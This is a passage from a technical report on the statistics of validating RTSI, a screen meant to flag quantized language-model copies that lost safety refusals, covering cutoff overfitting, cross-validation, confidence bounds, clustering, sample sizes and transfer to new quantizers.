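For RTSI, 1 in 11 is a rough guide. It may be slightly too high, because the 0.10 cutoff leaves a small margin below the Mistral row. It may also be too low, because the ten dangerous rows come from only five models, and copies of one model tend to behave alike. The same argument works with whole models, using the lowest dangerous score from each of the five. If a sixth model also has dangerous copies, there is a 1 in 6 chance that its lowest-scoring dangerous copy falls below all five scores, and so below a cutoff placed just under them.

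In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity* (2008), Leeflang and colleagues measured this kind of overestimation by simulating studies of medical diagnostic tests and choosing the best-looking cutoff in each study. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 people gave estimates of about 90%, and studies of 200 people gave about 86%. For a given sample size, the shape of the distribution of test results had little effect on the overestimation.

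*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* repeats the exercise with real patients. People who score at or above a cutoff on the questionnaire go on to further assessment. The researchers drew samples from a large pooled database, chose the best cutoff in each sample, and compared its accuracy there with the accuracy of a cutoff of 8 in the whole database. Samples of 100 people overstated sensitivity, or recall, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The error fell to 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity was never off by more than 0.6 points, probably because most people in such samples don't have depression, so specificity is estimated from many more people than sensitivity is. If dangerous models are rare, a screen's recall will likewise be less reliable than its specificity, and a matrix of 45 rows is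 smaller than any of these samples.

Leeflang and colleagues also tried more robust ways to choose a cutoff, which reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong. RTSI's ten dangerous scores show how much an assumption can matter. If a builder fits a bell curve to them and sets the cutoff to catch 95% of dangerous configurations, the cutoff is about 0.015, which flags 40 of the 45 rows. If the builder instead fits the bell curve to the logarithms of the scores, the cutoff is 0.099, which flags 22. Ten scores are too few to show which curve is right.

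A simpler precaution is to leave a margin. Lowering RTSI's cutoff from 0.10 to 0.05 would flag only four more rows, 26 instead of 22, and would catch some dangerous configurations that score lower than any dangerous ones in the matrix. The developer would still skip 19 of the 45 full evaluations. With a margin, the argument about the lowest score no longer gives the exact chance of a miss, but that chance can only go down.

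### What leave-one-out validation repeats

Kadadekar tried to check for overfitting with leave-one-out validation. The method removes one row, recalculates the weights and scaling ranges from the other 44, scores the removed row, and repeats this for all 45. The counts did not change, as the previous section noted.

The leave-one-out check was unlikely to give a different answer. A feature's scaling range depends only on its smallest and largest change, so removing a row alters the range only if that row holds one of those extremes. The four features have eight extremes in total, so removing any one of at least 37 of the 45 rows changes no range. The weights barely change either. When the researchers added four AWQ and GPTQ rows to the original 41, the three correlations they published for both sets all weakened by only 0.03 to 0.04, so their relative weights stayed almost the same. Removing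 a single row should usually change them even less.

The cutoff, in contrast, stayed at 0.10 throughout. The published scores allow a rough test of what would happen if the builder chose it again each time. With Mistral 7B at Q2_K removed, the lowest remaining dangerous score is 0.1322, and the next row down scores 0.1211. A cutoff anywhere between those two scores misses the Mistral row. When any of the other nine dangerous rows is removed instead, the Mistral row keeps the cutoff low enough to catch it. Recall is therefore 9 out of 10.

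With any score, if the builder always places the cutoff just below the lowest dangerous row, leave-one-out validation misses that row and no other, so recall is (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten dangerous rows that is 90%, close to the 91% from the formula. A leave-one-out recall of 100% usually means the builder kept the cutoff fixed or left a margin below the lowest dangerous row. RTSI's margin was large enough for its score to stay above 0.10 when the weights changed. That is some reassurance, but Kadadekar had already seen the Mistral row when choosing 0.10.

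Related rows also make leave-one-out validation easier to pass. *RTSI-Gated Quantization Routing*, Chimeraforge's Technical Report 163, points out that removing the GPTQ copy of Phi-2 leaves Phi-2's other quantized copies in the matrix, along with the GPTQ copies of other models. Eight of the ten dangerous rows have at least one other dangerous copy of the same model in the matrix. The validation therefore tests RTSI on another copy of a model already in the matrix rather than on a new model.

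In the same report, the area under the ROC curve is 0.8445 both before and after leave-one-out validation. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous row scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two values can match even if the weights change slightly, because the area depends only on the order of the scores.

Another problem is that 0.8445 is the area for the rows whose refusal rate fell by at least 5 percentage points on the 100 AdvBench requests, not for Kadadekar's ten dangerous rows. The report lists 17 such rows, but there are 18. Leaving out Qwen 7B at Q2_K reproduces 0.8445 exactly. That row's refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and floating-point rounding makes the computed difference very slightly smaller than 0.05, so the software probably dropped the row by accident. For the ten dangerous rows, which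 include this one, the published scores give an area of 0.79.

Chimeraforge set a pass mark of 0.75 for the leave-one-out area before running this analysis. That prevented anyone from changing the pass mark afterwards, but the table of scores already existed, and its rows had already influenced the weights. Chimeraforge describes its in-sample results as "partly tautological".

The best cutoff can also be unstable. Chimeraforge looked for the cutoff that avoids the most refusal loss for each configuration that a developer replaces with its baseline. This cutoff was 0.57 with the original scores, which replaces three configurations, and 0.45 with the leave-one-out scores, which replaces five. It changed this much even though each recalculation left out only one row.

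### Repeating every choice

A fair check repeats every choice the builder made using the known answers. *Selection bias in gene extraction* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that skipping one can make the error rate look too low. Earlier studies had reported that a handful of genes could classify cancer samples with almost no errors in cross-validation, which works like leave-one-out validation but can hold out several samples at a time. Those studies had picked the genes using all the samples, including the ones later held out. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection in every round, using only the remaining samples, the error rate was no longer zero.

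One of their datasets had 2,000 genes for 62 tissue samples, so some genes were bound to match the diagnoses by luck. Chance matches were much less likely for RTSI, whose builder chose four features from six published candidates, using about as many rows as there were tissue samples. The weakest of the four had a correlation of −0.456 with the change in refusal rate, which would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if the rows were independent. Feature selection is therefore probably a smaller source of optimism for RTSI than the cutoff. However, the list of candidates should include every variation the builder tried, such as different rules for how many words count as the opening of a refusal.

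Tuning can cause a similar problem even when a builder uses cross-validation throughout. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, created random datasets in which the two groups did not differ at all. They tuned two common types of classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, which favors settings that scored well partly by chance. The estimated error rate was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for one type and on 38% for the other. On new data, neither type did better than guessing.

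Nested cross-validation avoids this by separating the data used to make choices from the data used to judge the result. For a triage screen it would work as follows:

1. Set aside one row, or preferably a group of related rows.
2. Build the whole screen from the remaining rows, including its features, weights, scaling ranges and cutoff. To choose between several versions, run a second cross-validation within these rows.
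3. Apply the finished screen to the rows set aside and record which ones it flags.
4. Repeat until every row has been set aside once, then count how many dangerous rows the screens flagged.

Varma and Simon found that this procedure gave error estimates very close to those on new data. Each round produces a slightly different screen, so the procedure estimates how well the builder's method works, not one particular set of weights. The builder therefore has to write the method as rules that a computer can repeat, such as "place the cutoff just below the lowest dangerous score", rather than choosing 0.10 because it looks right on a graph. The builder also needs to keep the definition of danger fixed, because changing it between rounds changes what is being measured.

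The bootstrap offers another way to estimate optimism while still using the whole matrix to build the final screen:

1. Build the screen on the full matrix and record its in-sample recall.
2. Make a new matrix of the same size by drawing rows at random from the original, putting each one back after drawing it. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new screen from this matrix, repeating every choice.
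4. Measure the new screen's recall on the matrix that produced it and on the original matrix. The first figure minus the second is an estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times, average the estimates and subtract the average from the recall in step 1.

The correction can be too small. Suppose the builder chooses only the cutoff and always sets it just below the lowest dangerous score. The new matrix contains ten draws from the ten dangerous rows. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that they leave out the lowest-scoring row, in which case the cutoff is too high and the new screen misses that row, and possibly others, in the original matrix. The average number of misses is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰ + … + 0.1¹⁰, or 0.49 rows out of ten. The estimated optimism is therefore 4.9 points, and the corrected recall is 95%.

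The formula gives 91% for the same builder, so the bootstrap removes only a little over half of the optimism. The original matrix is too easy a test because it shares most of its dangerous rows with the matrix that produced the new screen. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend a modified version, the .632+ bootstrap, for rules that fit their data very closely. For a cutoff placed this way, choosing the cutoff again in each round of leave-one-out validation is simpler and more accurate.

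Neither method creates new data, even when repeated. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Routeability Before Routing* with routers, programs that choose a language model to answer each prompt. They had the scores of 66 models on four benchmarks and split each benchmark 30 different ways into data for building routers and data for testing them. They made their tuning choices without using the test prompts, as nested validation requires. But the 30 splits reused the same prompts, and the researchers stress that these are not 30 independent datasets.

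Several of Lu and colleagues' results looked weaker once they analysed the prompts themselves instead of treating the divisions as separate evidence. On the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, a router had seemed to beat the best single model. The new analysis still favoured the router slightly, but the p-value was 0.09 after a correction for the number of tests, so they downgraded the claim. They withdrew another claim, about compressing the description of each prompt, because its margin of error included zero. A third, about a different type of prediction method, held up. The 45 rounds of RTSI's leave-one-out validation also reuse the same rows, so they would not be 45 separate confirmations even if they all gave the same answer.

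### Better than chance, but not better than a format label

Overfitting alone is unlikely to explain RTSI's result. If the scores were random and the rows independent, all ten dangerous rows would land among the 22 highest scores only once in about 5,000 tries:

(22 × 21 × … × 13) / (45 × 44 × … × 36) ≈ 0.0002

This calculation already allows for the choice of cutoff, because wherever the builder sets it, a random score can catch all ten dangerous rows with 22 flags or fewer only if those rows all rank in the top 22. The calculation doesn't allow for trying several scores and keeping the best, but a builder who tried 100 unrelated random scores would still have only a 2% chance of finding one that did this well.

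The 1 in 5,000 figure is weak because it assumes that the rows are independent. All ten dangerous rows are in four of the eight quantized formats: AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. A random choice of four formats from the eight would be exactly those four 1 time in 70. If danger depends mainly on the format, 1 in 70 is a fairer measure of how surprising the result is than 1 in 5,000.

RTSI is therefore best compared with the rule from the previous section that flags every copy in those four formats. That rule also has perfect recall, with 23 flags to RTSI's 22, and the two disagree on only three rows. RTSI flags the 1-billion-parameter Llama at Q5_K_M, which the format rule clears. The format rule flags the 3-billion-parameter Llama at Q2_K and Qwen 7B at Q3_K_S, which RTSI clears. None of the three is on Kadadekar's list, so recall on that list can't show which rule is better.

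The format rule was also chosen in hindsight, so it needs the same test. Suppose its builder flags every format that has at least one dangerous row. Only one Q3_K_S row is dangerous, the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Without that row, the builder would have no reason to flag Q3_K_S and would miss that model. Leave-one-out recall is therefore 9 out of 10, the same as for RTSI when the builder chooses the cutoff again each time.

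A version based on bits per weight does slightly better. According to Banterhearts, Q2_K uses 2.63 bits per weight, Q3_K_S uses 3.44, AWQ and GPTQ use about 4.0, and Q4_K_M uses 4.85, so the four dangerous formats are the four with the fewest bits. A builder could flag every copy with no more bits per weight than the least compressed dangerous row. Seven dangerous rows share that value of about 4.0, so removing any one of them doesn't change the rule, and leave-one-out recall is 10 out of 10. Any cutoff between 4.0 and 4.85 separates the dangerous formats from Q4_K_M. Banterhearts concludes that bits per weight do not predict safety across formats, because AWQ and GPTQ did far worse than the slightly larger Q4_K_M, but that is a good objection only to fitting a straight line to the results.

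The number of bits is still not a good screen in general. Kaya's three models behaved differently from one another at 4 bits, and a registry that mostly distributes AWQ and GPTQ copies would save nothing by flagging all of them. However, RTSI also flagged all eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies in this matrix.

RTSI would be more useful than a format label if it could tell dangerous copies from safe ones in the same formats. The four low-bit formats include ten dangerous rows and 13 others, which makes 130 pairs of one dangerous row and one other. The dangerous row has the higher RTSI score in 56 of these pairs, or 43%, slightly worse than chance. On Kadadekar's definition of danger, RTSI's success in this matrix comes entirely from scoring the low-bit formats higher than the rest. Over all 45 rows, the format label has an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, counting ties as half, compared with RTSI's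 0.79.

The comparison understates RTSI's performance in one respect, because the 13 other rows include the six that lost both refusals and quality, several of which have very high RTSI scores. If those six count as dangerous, the four formats contain 16 dangerous rows and seven others. Pairing each dangerous row with each of the others gives 112 pairs, and the dangerous row has the higher score in 88 of them (79%). RTSI therefore seems to detect a loss of refusals within these formats. But much of that success comes from models whose quality had also fallen, which an ordinary quality check could already have caught.

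## Working out how much a small set of models can prove

RTSI flagged all ten dangerous configurations in Kadadekar's matrix, but a mediocre screen can also do this by luck. If the cases are independent, a screen that catches 80% of dangerous configurations in the long run will catch all of a random ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The figure is 35% for a screen that catches 90% and 3% for one that catches 70%. A perfect result on ten cases is therefore good evidence that a screen isn't poor, but it can't distinguish an excellent screen from a fairly good one.

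The number of prompts doesn't change this. Kadadekar's 220 refusal prompts and 51 rows produced over 11,000 replies, but those replies only show which rows are dangerous. The evidence about recall still comes from ten dangerous rows, all of which the screen caught.

### Bounds for ten out of ten

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Kadadekar uses the Wilson method and gives 0.72 as the lower end of the interval for RTSI's recall. When a screen catches all *n* dangerous cases, the Wilson lower bound is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²). RTSI caught all 10, so its lower bound is 10 / 13.84. This result is compatible with a screen that misses more than a quarter of dangerous configurations.

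The exact method finds the lowest true recall at which ten hits in a row would still be at least 5% likely. Solving *r*¹⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.74. This is higher than Wilson's figure because it is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end. The exact two-sided interval splits that risk between both ends and starts at 0.69. A one-sided bound suits a developer who only wants to know how low the recall might be.

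The rule of three approximates the exact one-sided bound. If a screen misses none of *n* cases, its recall is probably at least 1 − 3/*n*. The approximation is good when there are more than about 30 cases. For ten cases it gives 0.70, which is slightly below the exact bound.

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The exact method is still better for a promise about safety, because its actual error rate never exceeds the stated one. The rule of three is mainly useful for checking someone else's claim without a computer.

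The textbook error bar, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the estimate, is useless here because it shrinks to zero when the score is 100%, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. The bootstrap has the same defect, because resampling ten hits always gives ten hits. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) describes a medical study in which researchers tested a prediction model on data with a single outcome event and reported a perfect score, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

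Arawjo (2026) simulated small AI evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo's software uses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would give none for ten dangerous rows.

A miss or two lowers the bound quickly:

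| Dangerous rows caught | Estimated recall | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |

The last line applies to RTSI when only the jailbreak prompts are used to classify rows as dangerous. Under that definition, the data can't rule out a screen that misses half of the dangerous rows.

All these intervals assume that the labels are right, and high agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are. In Arawjo's simulations, tests run directly on a model judge's yes-or-no labels still gave too many false positives when the judge agreed well with people, although better agreement helped. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the replies, then using those labels to estimate and correct for the judge's bias.

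### Ten rows from five models

The ten dangerous rows come from only five models, so they are not ten independent cases. Three are copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama, three are copies of Mistral 7B, two are copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and Phi-2 and Qwen 7B account for one each. If RTSI measures the style of Mistral's refusals well, the screen will probably catch all three Mistral copies, and the second and third add little evidence.

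Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the sample a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. For a screen, each model is a cluster, and ρ measures how strongly a hit or miss on one dangerous copy predicts the result on another copy of the same model. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

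Kadadekar's matrix averages two dangerous rows per affected model. If copies of one model always share the same result, the correlation ρ is 1, the design effect is 2, and the ten rows give as much information as five independent ones. Wilson's lower bound then falls to 5 / 8.84, or 0.57, and the exact one-sided bound to 0.55. If ρ is 0.5, the ten rows are equivalent to 6.7 independent ones and Wilson's bound is 0.63. The two Llama models may also resemble each other. If whole families behave alike, there are four independent cases and Wilson's bound is 0.51.

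Nobody can estimate ρ from these ten rows because RTSI caught all ten, so the results don't vary. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* deals with a similar gap, since its data had no patient identifiers to show which hospital stays belonged to the same person. The paper tries a range of correlations and reports the weakest one that would overturn each result. For RTSI, the claim that recall is at least 70% fails once ρ exceeds about 0.12. The claim that recall is above 50% holds even when ρ is 1, provided the five models are independent.

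The design effect is only a rough correction with so few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with questions in related groups and found that even standard error bars adjusted for the grouping were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width.

The formula also helps a builder decide which configurations to test. Thirty copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 30 / 15.5, or 1.9 independent cases. Adding more copies can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is two. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a survey in which researchers faced the same choice. Laboratory data were cheap to collect once a medical practice had joined, so they included an average of 121 patients from each. Interviews were expensive, so they interviewed only 14 or 15 patients per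 practice. Full safety evaluations are also expensive, and a builder who can run 100 of them will learn more about recall by testing a few formats of many models than by testing every format of a few models.

A study should at least record which model each row came from and report recall per row and per model. *Prospective comparison of the diagnostic accuracy of 18F-FDG PET/MRI, MRI, CT* reported accuracy for scans of breast cancer patients both per tumour site and per patient, and widened its confidence intervals to allow for clustering. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* could only count images because its data didn't link them to patients, and it acknowledges that its Wilson intervals treat every image as a separate case. RTSI's recall is ten of ten rows and five of five models.

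### How many dangerous configurations a study needs

Researchers can also use the exact bound to work out how many dangerous cases a study needs. To show with 95% confidence that a screen's recall is at least *R*, a study in which the screen misses nothing needs *n* dangerous cases, where *R*ⁿ is 0.05 or less. The table gives this number, the number needed if the screen misses one case, and the average number of full evaluations needed to find enough dangerous cases for a result with no misses.

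| Recall to show | Dangerous cases, no misses | Dangerous cases, one miss | Full evaluations if 10% are dangerous | Full evaluations if 2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 290 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 590 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 2,990 | 14,950 |

The study that needs the fewest full evaluations would still need almost as many as there were files in Patodiya's census of the Ollama library. The table's figures also assume that cases are independent. If each affected model supplies three dangerous copies with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2 and every figure doubles.

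Even a good screen will often fail the smallest study, which requires it to catch all 29 dangerous cases. A screen with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of doing so (0.95²⁹). Builders should therefore plan for some misses. They should also decide the sample size before seeing the results, so that they aren't tempted to stop just after a run of hits.

Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 events, meaning patients who have the outcome the model predicts. Collins and colleagues tested this by drawing samples from the records of over two million British patients. They took 10,000 samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, and measured how well six published models performed in each. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200. The confidence intervals for one common measure of ranking accuracy became reliable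 only at about 200.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules a starting point and prefer to calculate a sample size for each model. In their example, a model predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Validating it takes at least 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, mainly because doctors use the predicted probabilities themselves, so the study has to check that they match how often patients deteriorate. Measuring only how well the model ranks patients by risk would take 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorate.

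The target of 408 events doesn't apply to a screen that only flags or clears, because such a screen needs no check of predicted probabilities. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* adapts the sample size calculations to measures that depend on a cutoff, such as recall. By the usual formula for a proportion, estimating a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 139 dangerous cases. With 100 cases and 90 hits, Wilson's interval runs from 83% to 94%. The old rule of 100 events is therefore reasonable for a screen, and Kadadekar's matrix has 10.

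### Comparing two screens on the same rows

RTSI had ten hits, the number of different openings per refusal had nine, and the fall in the refusal rate had eight. Because all the screens were tested on the same rows, the right way to compare two of them is McNemar's test, which uses only the rows where they disagree. If the two screens are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on any of those rows.

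RTSI caught the one dangerous row that the nine-out-of-ten screen missed. If the two screens were equally good, that disagreement would be a coin toss, and a single toss always favours one side, so the exact two-sided p-value is 1.0. RTSI also caught both rows that the eight-out-of-ten screen missed. Two tosses match half the time, so the p-value there is 0.5. Another screen would have to miss six of the ten rows for the p-value to fall below 0.05 (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03), and the weakest one in Kadadekar's comparison missed four.

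Arawjo recommends a less cautious version, the mid-p test, for small paired comparisons. It lowers the two p-values to 0.5 and 0.25, which doesn't change the conclusion. These ten rows give little reason to expect RTSI's advantage to hold on other models, but they don't show that the screens are equally good.

Better evidence would need many more dangerous cases. Suppose one screen catches every dangerous configuration its rival catches, plus another 10% of all dangerous configurations. A study would need about 60 dangerous cases, on average, to find the six disagreements. Comparing RTSI with the list of file formats is even harder because both caught all ten dangerous cases, so there are no disagreements to test.

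### Guarantees that hold for any score

Some methods choose a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee on how often it will miss, whatever the score measures and however its values are spread. Conformal risk control is one of them. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, use it to choose which language models should answer a prompt, so that the chance of leaving out every suitable model stays below a chosen limit. For a screen it would work as follows:

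1. Collect *n* dangerous configurations that played no part in building the score.
2. For each possible cutoff, count how many of them the screen would miss.
3. Use the highest cutoff for which (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than the allowed chance of a miss.

Adding 1 counts the next dangerous configuration as a miss until shown otherwise. With no misses, the formula gives 1 / (*n* + 1), as did the earlier argument about the lowest dangerous score.

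RTSI's ten dangerous scores show what happens with few cases. They did help to build the score, so this is only an illustration:

| Allowed chance of a miss | Highest cutoff | Rows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1322 | 20 of 45 |
| 10% | 0.1066 | 22 of 45 |
| 5% | none | all 45 |

Ten cases cannot support a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a developer asks for 5%, the screen can meet that limit only by flagging every model, so the guarantee holds but doesn't help the developer choose which models to test.

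Conformal risk control limits the chance of a miss on average over all the sets of cases a builder might have collected, so a builder with an unlucky set can still end up with a much worse screen. Learn-then-Test, a related method, gives a stronger guarantee: with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the particular screen in use meets its target. The difference is large when there are few cases. If a builder sets the cutoff at the lowest of ten dangerous scores, expected recall on new cases is 91%, but there is a 5% chance that the true recall is below 74%. The 74% figure is the exact bound from earlier, which therefore still holds when the builder chooses the cutoff from the same ten cases, but not when the weights also come from them. A builder needs nine dangerous cases to guarantee 90% recall on average, and 29 to guarantee it with 95% confidence.

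*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) applies the stronger kind of guarantee to a program that sends each input to either a cheap model or an expensive one. The paper uses exact bounds to limit the share of bad results among the inputs sent to the cheap model. If no cutoff meets the limit, the program sends every input to the expensive model.

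Their search for a cutoff seems to weaken the guarantee. They start with the cutoff that sends the most inputs to the cheap model and try stricter ones until one passes, arguing that a fixed order removes the need to correct for repeated testing. But the principle they cite, fixed-sequence testing, requires stopping at the first failure. Their search continues after failures, so it can test several bad cutoffs, any of which could pass by luck. The safe procedure goes from strict to lenient. For a screen, this means starting with a cutoff so low that it flags everything, raising it step by step, and keeping the last value before the first failure.

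These guarantees also hold only if the next dangerous configuration resembles a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Several copies of one model break that assumption, and so does a new quantizer. Uddin and colleagues had about 300 cases to set each cutoff, because their cases were easy to produce. Cases for a safety screen are harder to get, because each one is a dangerous configuration that somebody has already put through a full evaluation.

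### Working with a small matrix

Nobody has 29 independent dangerous models, let alone 299, but a small matrix is better than none, and groups with small matrices can pool them. Riley and colleagues suggest the same for medicine, where researchers combine patient records from several studies or hospitals. Six groups with five independent dangerous models each would have 30 cases, enough to support a claim of 90% recall if the screen caught them all. The groups would have to use the same frozen screen and the same definition of danger, and record the model and stack behind every row so that the analysis could allow for clustering.

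A single group can still report a bound instead of a bare percentage, without further testing. For RTSI, it would be fair to say that it caught all ten dangerous rows, which came from five models, and that its recall on similar models is at least 55% with 95% confidence if the five are independent. Even this bound is generous, because it ignores the fitting of the weights.

Developers can also use the score to decide which models to test first, without using it to clear any. Chimeraforge's figures suggest that RTSI has some value for this. The nine rows with the highest scores, a fifth of the matrix, account for 76% of the refusals lost on the 100 AdvBench requests. The top six account for 61%, compared with 43% for the six GPTQ copies, the worst single format. These figures are in-sample, and a quality check would also have caught several of the worst rows. Ranking by score helps less in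 finding the ten dangerous rows on Kadadekar's list. A tester following that order would find three of them in the first nine evaluations, compared with an average of two in a random order, and six in the first 14, compared with about three.

A screen that only sets the order of testing needs no minimum recall if every model is tested before release, because a low score then only delays finding a dangerous model. If the testing budget runs out and the developer releases the remaining models untested, the score of the last model tested becomes a cutoff, and the developer again needs to know how many dangerous models fall below it.

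## Moving a screen to new models, quantizers and inference software

All the bounds in the previous section assume that the next configurations resemble those in the matrix. But developers want a screen for models that are newer than the matrix, often with a different quantizer or different inference software. Four things can change in such a move, and each needs a different repair:

- **The scale of the score.** The same behaviour gets a higher or lower number.
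- **The link between score and danger.** A score that used to indicate safe behaviour now goes with dangerous behaviour.
- **The mix of cases.** Dangerous configurations become rarer or more common, or milder or more severe.
- **The judge.** A different judge, or the same judge on different prompts, decides which replies are refusals.

### The same behaviour, a different score

RTSI takes its scaling ranges from the matrix, so recalculating them on a new matrix can change every score. Suppose the new matrix includes a few badly damaged copies that double the range of every feature. The score for Mistral 7B at Q2_K would fall from 0.107 to 0.053, below the 0.10 cutoff, and the screen would clear the model even though its replies hadn't changed. If every score in Chimeraforge's 45-row table halved in this way, the cutoff would flag 16 rows instead of 22 and catch seven of the ten dangerous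 ones.

RTSI's own ranges can't all double, because three of its four features can't change by more than 100 percentage points, and the largest changes in the original matrix were already more than half of that. But refusal length has no such limit, and the Mistral row is only 0.007 above the cutoff, so one model with very long refusals might be enough to move that row below it.

If every copy in the matrix is only lightly compressed, the screen makes the opposite error, because a narrow range turns small differences into high scores. The row with the largest change in a feature always gets that feature's full weight. The smallest of the four original weights is about 0.18, so with the 0.10 cutoff the screen would flag at least one row even if every copy were harmless. In a matrix of badly damaged copies, a row with the smallest change in every feature would score zero.

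A developer can avoid these problems by keeping the original ranges. A new configuration may then get a rescaled value above 1, which does no harm because the screen should flag it anyway. But keeping the ranges works only if a given change in wording means the same thing in every model and the new software measures it in the same way. Model families split text into tokens differently, for instance, so the same refusal can have two different lengths in tokens.

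Kadadekar tells users to recompute the weights and ranges if they change the judge family, test models with 13 billion parameters or more, or use multi-turn or non-English prompts. These instructions don't include choosing a new cutoff, although Kadadekar says elsewhere that the cutoffs also come from the original matrix. A user who follows them literally would combine new ranges with the old cutoff, the combination that clears the Mistral row in the example above.

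### A score of zero from missing data

Kadadekar tried RTSI on outside data once, using JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak prompts and replies. The trial used replies from two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-13B. Llama refused 79 of 100 prompts, with the same opening every time. Vicuna, the model mentioned earlier that scored 0.0, refused none and began every reply with the name of the character that the prompt had told it to play. With no refusals to measure, all four features were missing, and the software classified Vicuna's result as "Low".

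Kadadekar set the result aside. The comparison was also unsuitable for RTSI, which is meant for compressed copies of one model, not two different models. But an automatic pipeline that used only the score would have cleared a model that refused none of 100 jailbreak prompts.

The earlier rule about too few refusals is therefore part of a broader rule that missing input must send a configuration to full evaluation. This applies if any feature is undefined, if the configuration has no baseline, or if it refused too rarely for the features to mean much. In Kadadekar's matrix, a minimum of 20 refusals out of 100 would flag four rows: the GPTQ copy of Phi-2 and three copies of Mistral 7B. All four are dangerous and RTSI already flags them, so the rule would add no evaluations. It would also flag Mistral 7B at Q2_K however the developer scaled the scores. The minimum of 20 was chosen in hindsight,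 like RTSI's own cutoff, and would need testing on other models.

*Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) builds a similar precaution into a screen for models that control robots. The screen uses recorded data to predict whether quantization will worsen a model's performance. It accepts a configuration below one threshold, rejects it above a higher one, and defers in between. It also defers on every configuration if either group of examples needed to set the thresholds is empty. Deferred configurations need direct testing before deployment. In a triage screen for safety, "reject" and "defer" would both lead to full evaluation, and only an explicit "accept" would let a model skip it.

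### The same score, a different danger

A developer can use arithmetic to correct a change in the score's scale, but not a change in how the score relates to danger. The Llama-2 replies suggest how the second kind of change could happen. A compressed copy might refuse 40 of the 100 prompts instead of 79, but keep the same opening and the same average length. Three of RTSI's features would not change, and the number of different openings per refusal would rise from 1 in 79 to 1 in 40, or by 1.2 percentage points. With the original weights and approximate ranges, the copy would score about 0.004 and pass, although it had lost about half its refusals. A cutoff low enough to catch it would flag 42 of the 45 rows in the original matrix.

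RTSI depends on refusals becoming less uniform as they become rarer. This pattern was broadly true of the models in Kadadekar's matrix, but a model trained to refuse with one fixed sentence might behave like the imaginary copy.

Rules based on a file's quantization recipe can also fail to transfer between model sizes. Patodiya studied two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder in the Ollama library, both quantized without a calibration text, and confirmed by rebuilding the files from the original weights that both sizes used the same recipe. At four low-bit levels, the 1.5-billion-parameter files solved 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter files solved none. Somebody who had tested only the smaller model would have accepted the recipe and wrongly cleared the four larger files.

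File size doesn't explain the difference. A 3-billion-parameter model in another format solved all 15 tasks with a 1.8-gigabyte file, while one of the four failures was 1.7 gigabytes. These tests measured coding, not safety, but they are a reason for caution about any rule that depends on one recipe having the same effect on every model.

Files with the same format label can also differ in precision. The files labelled 2-bit and 3-bit for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model actually use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, because many of its weight matrices are too narrow for the low-bit formats and the quantizer substitutes 4-bit ones. For another model, phi3.5-mini, a newer version of the quantizer stores 32 blocks of weights more precisely under the same Q2_K label, which raised the model's score from 0 to 21 of 164 tasks. The list of file formats that performed as well as RTSI in Kadadekar's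 matrix could therefore become outdated after a software update.

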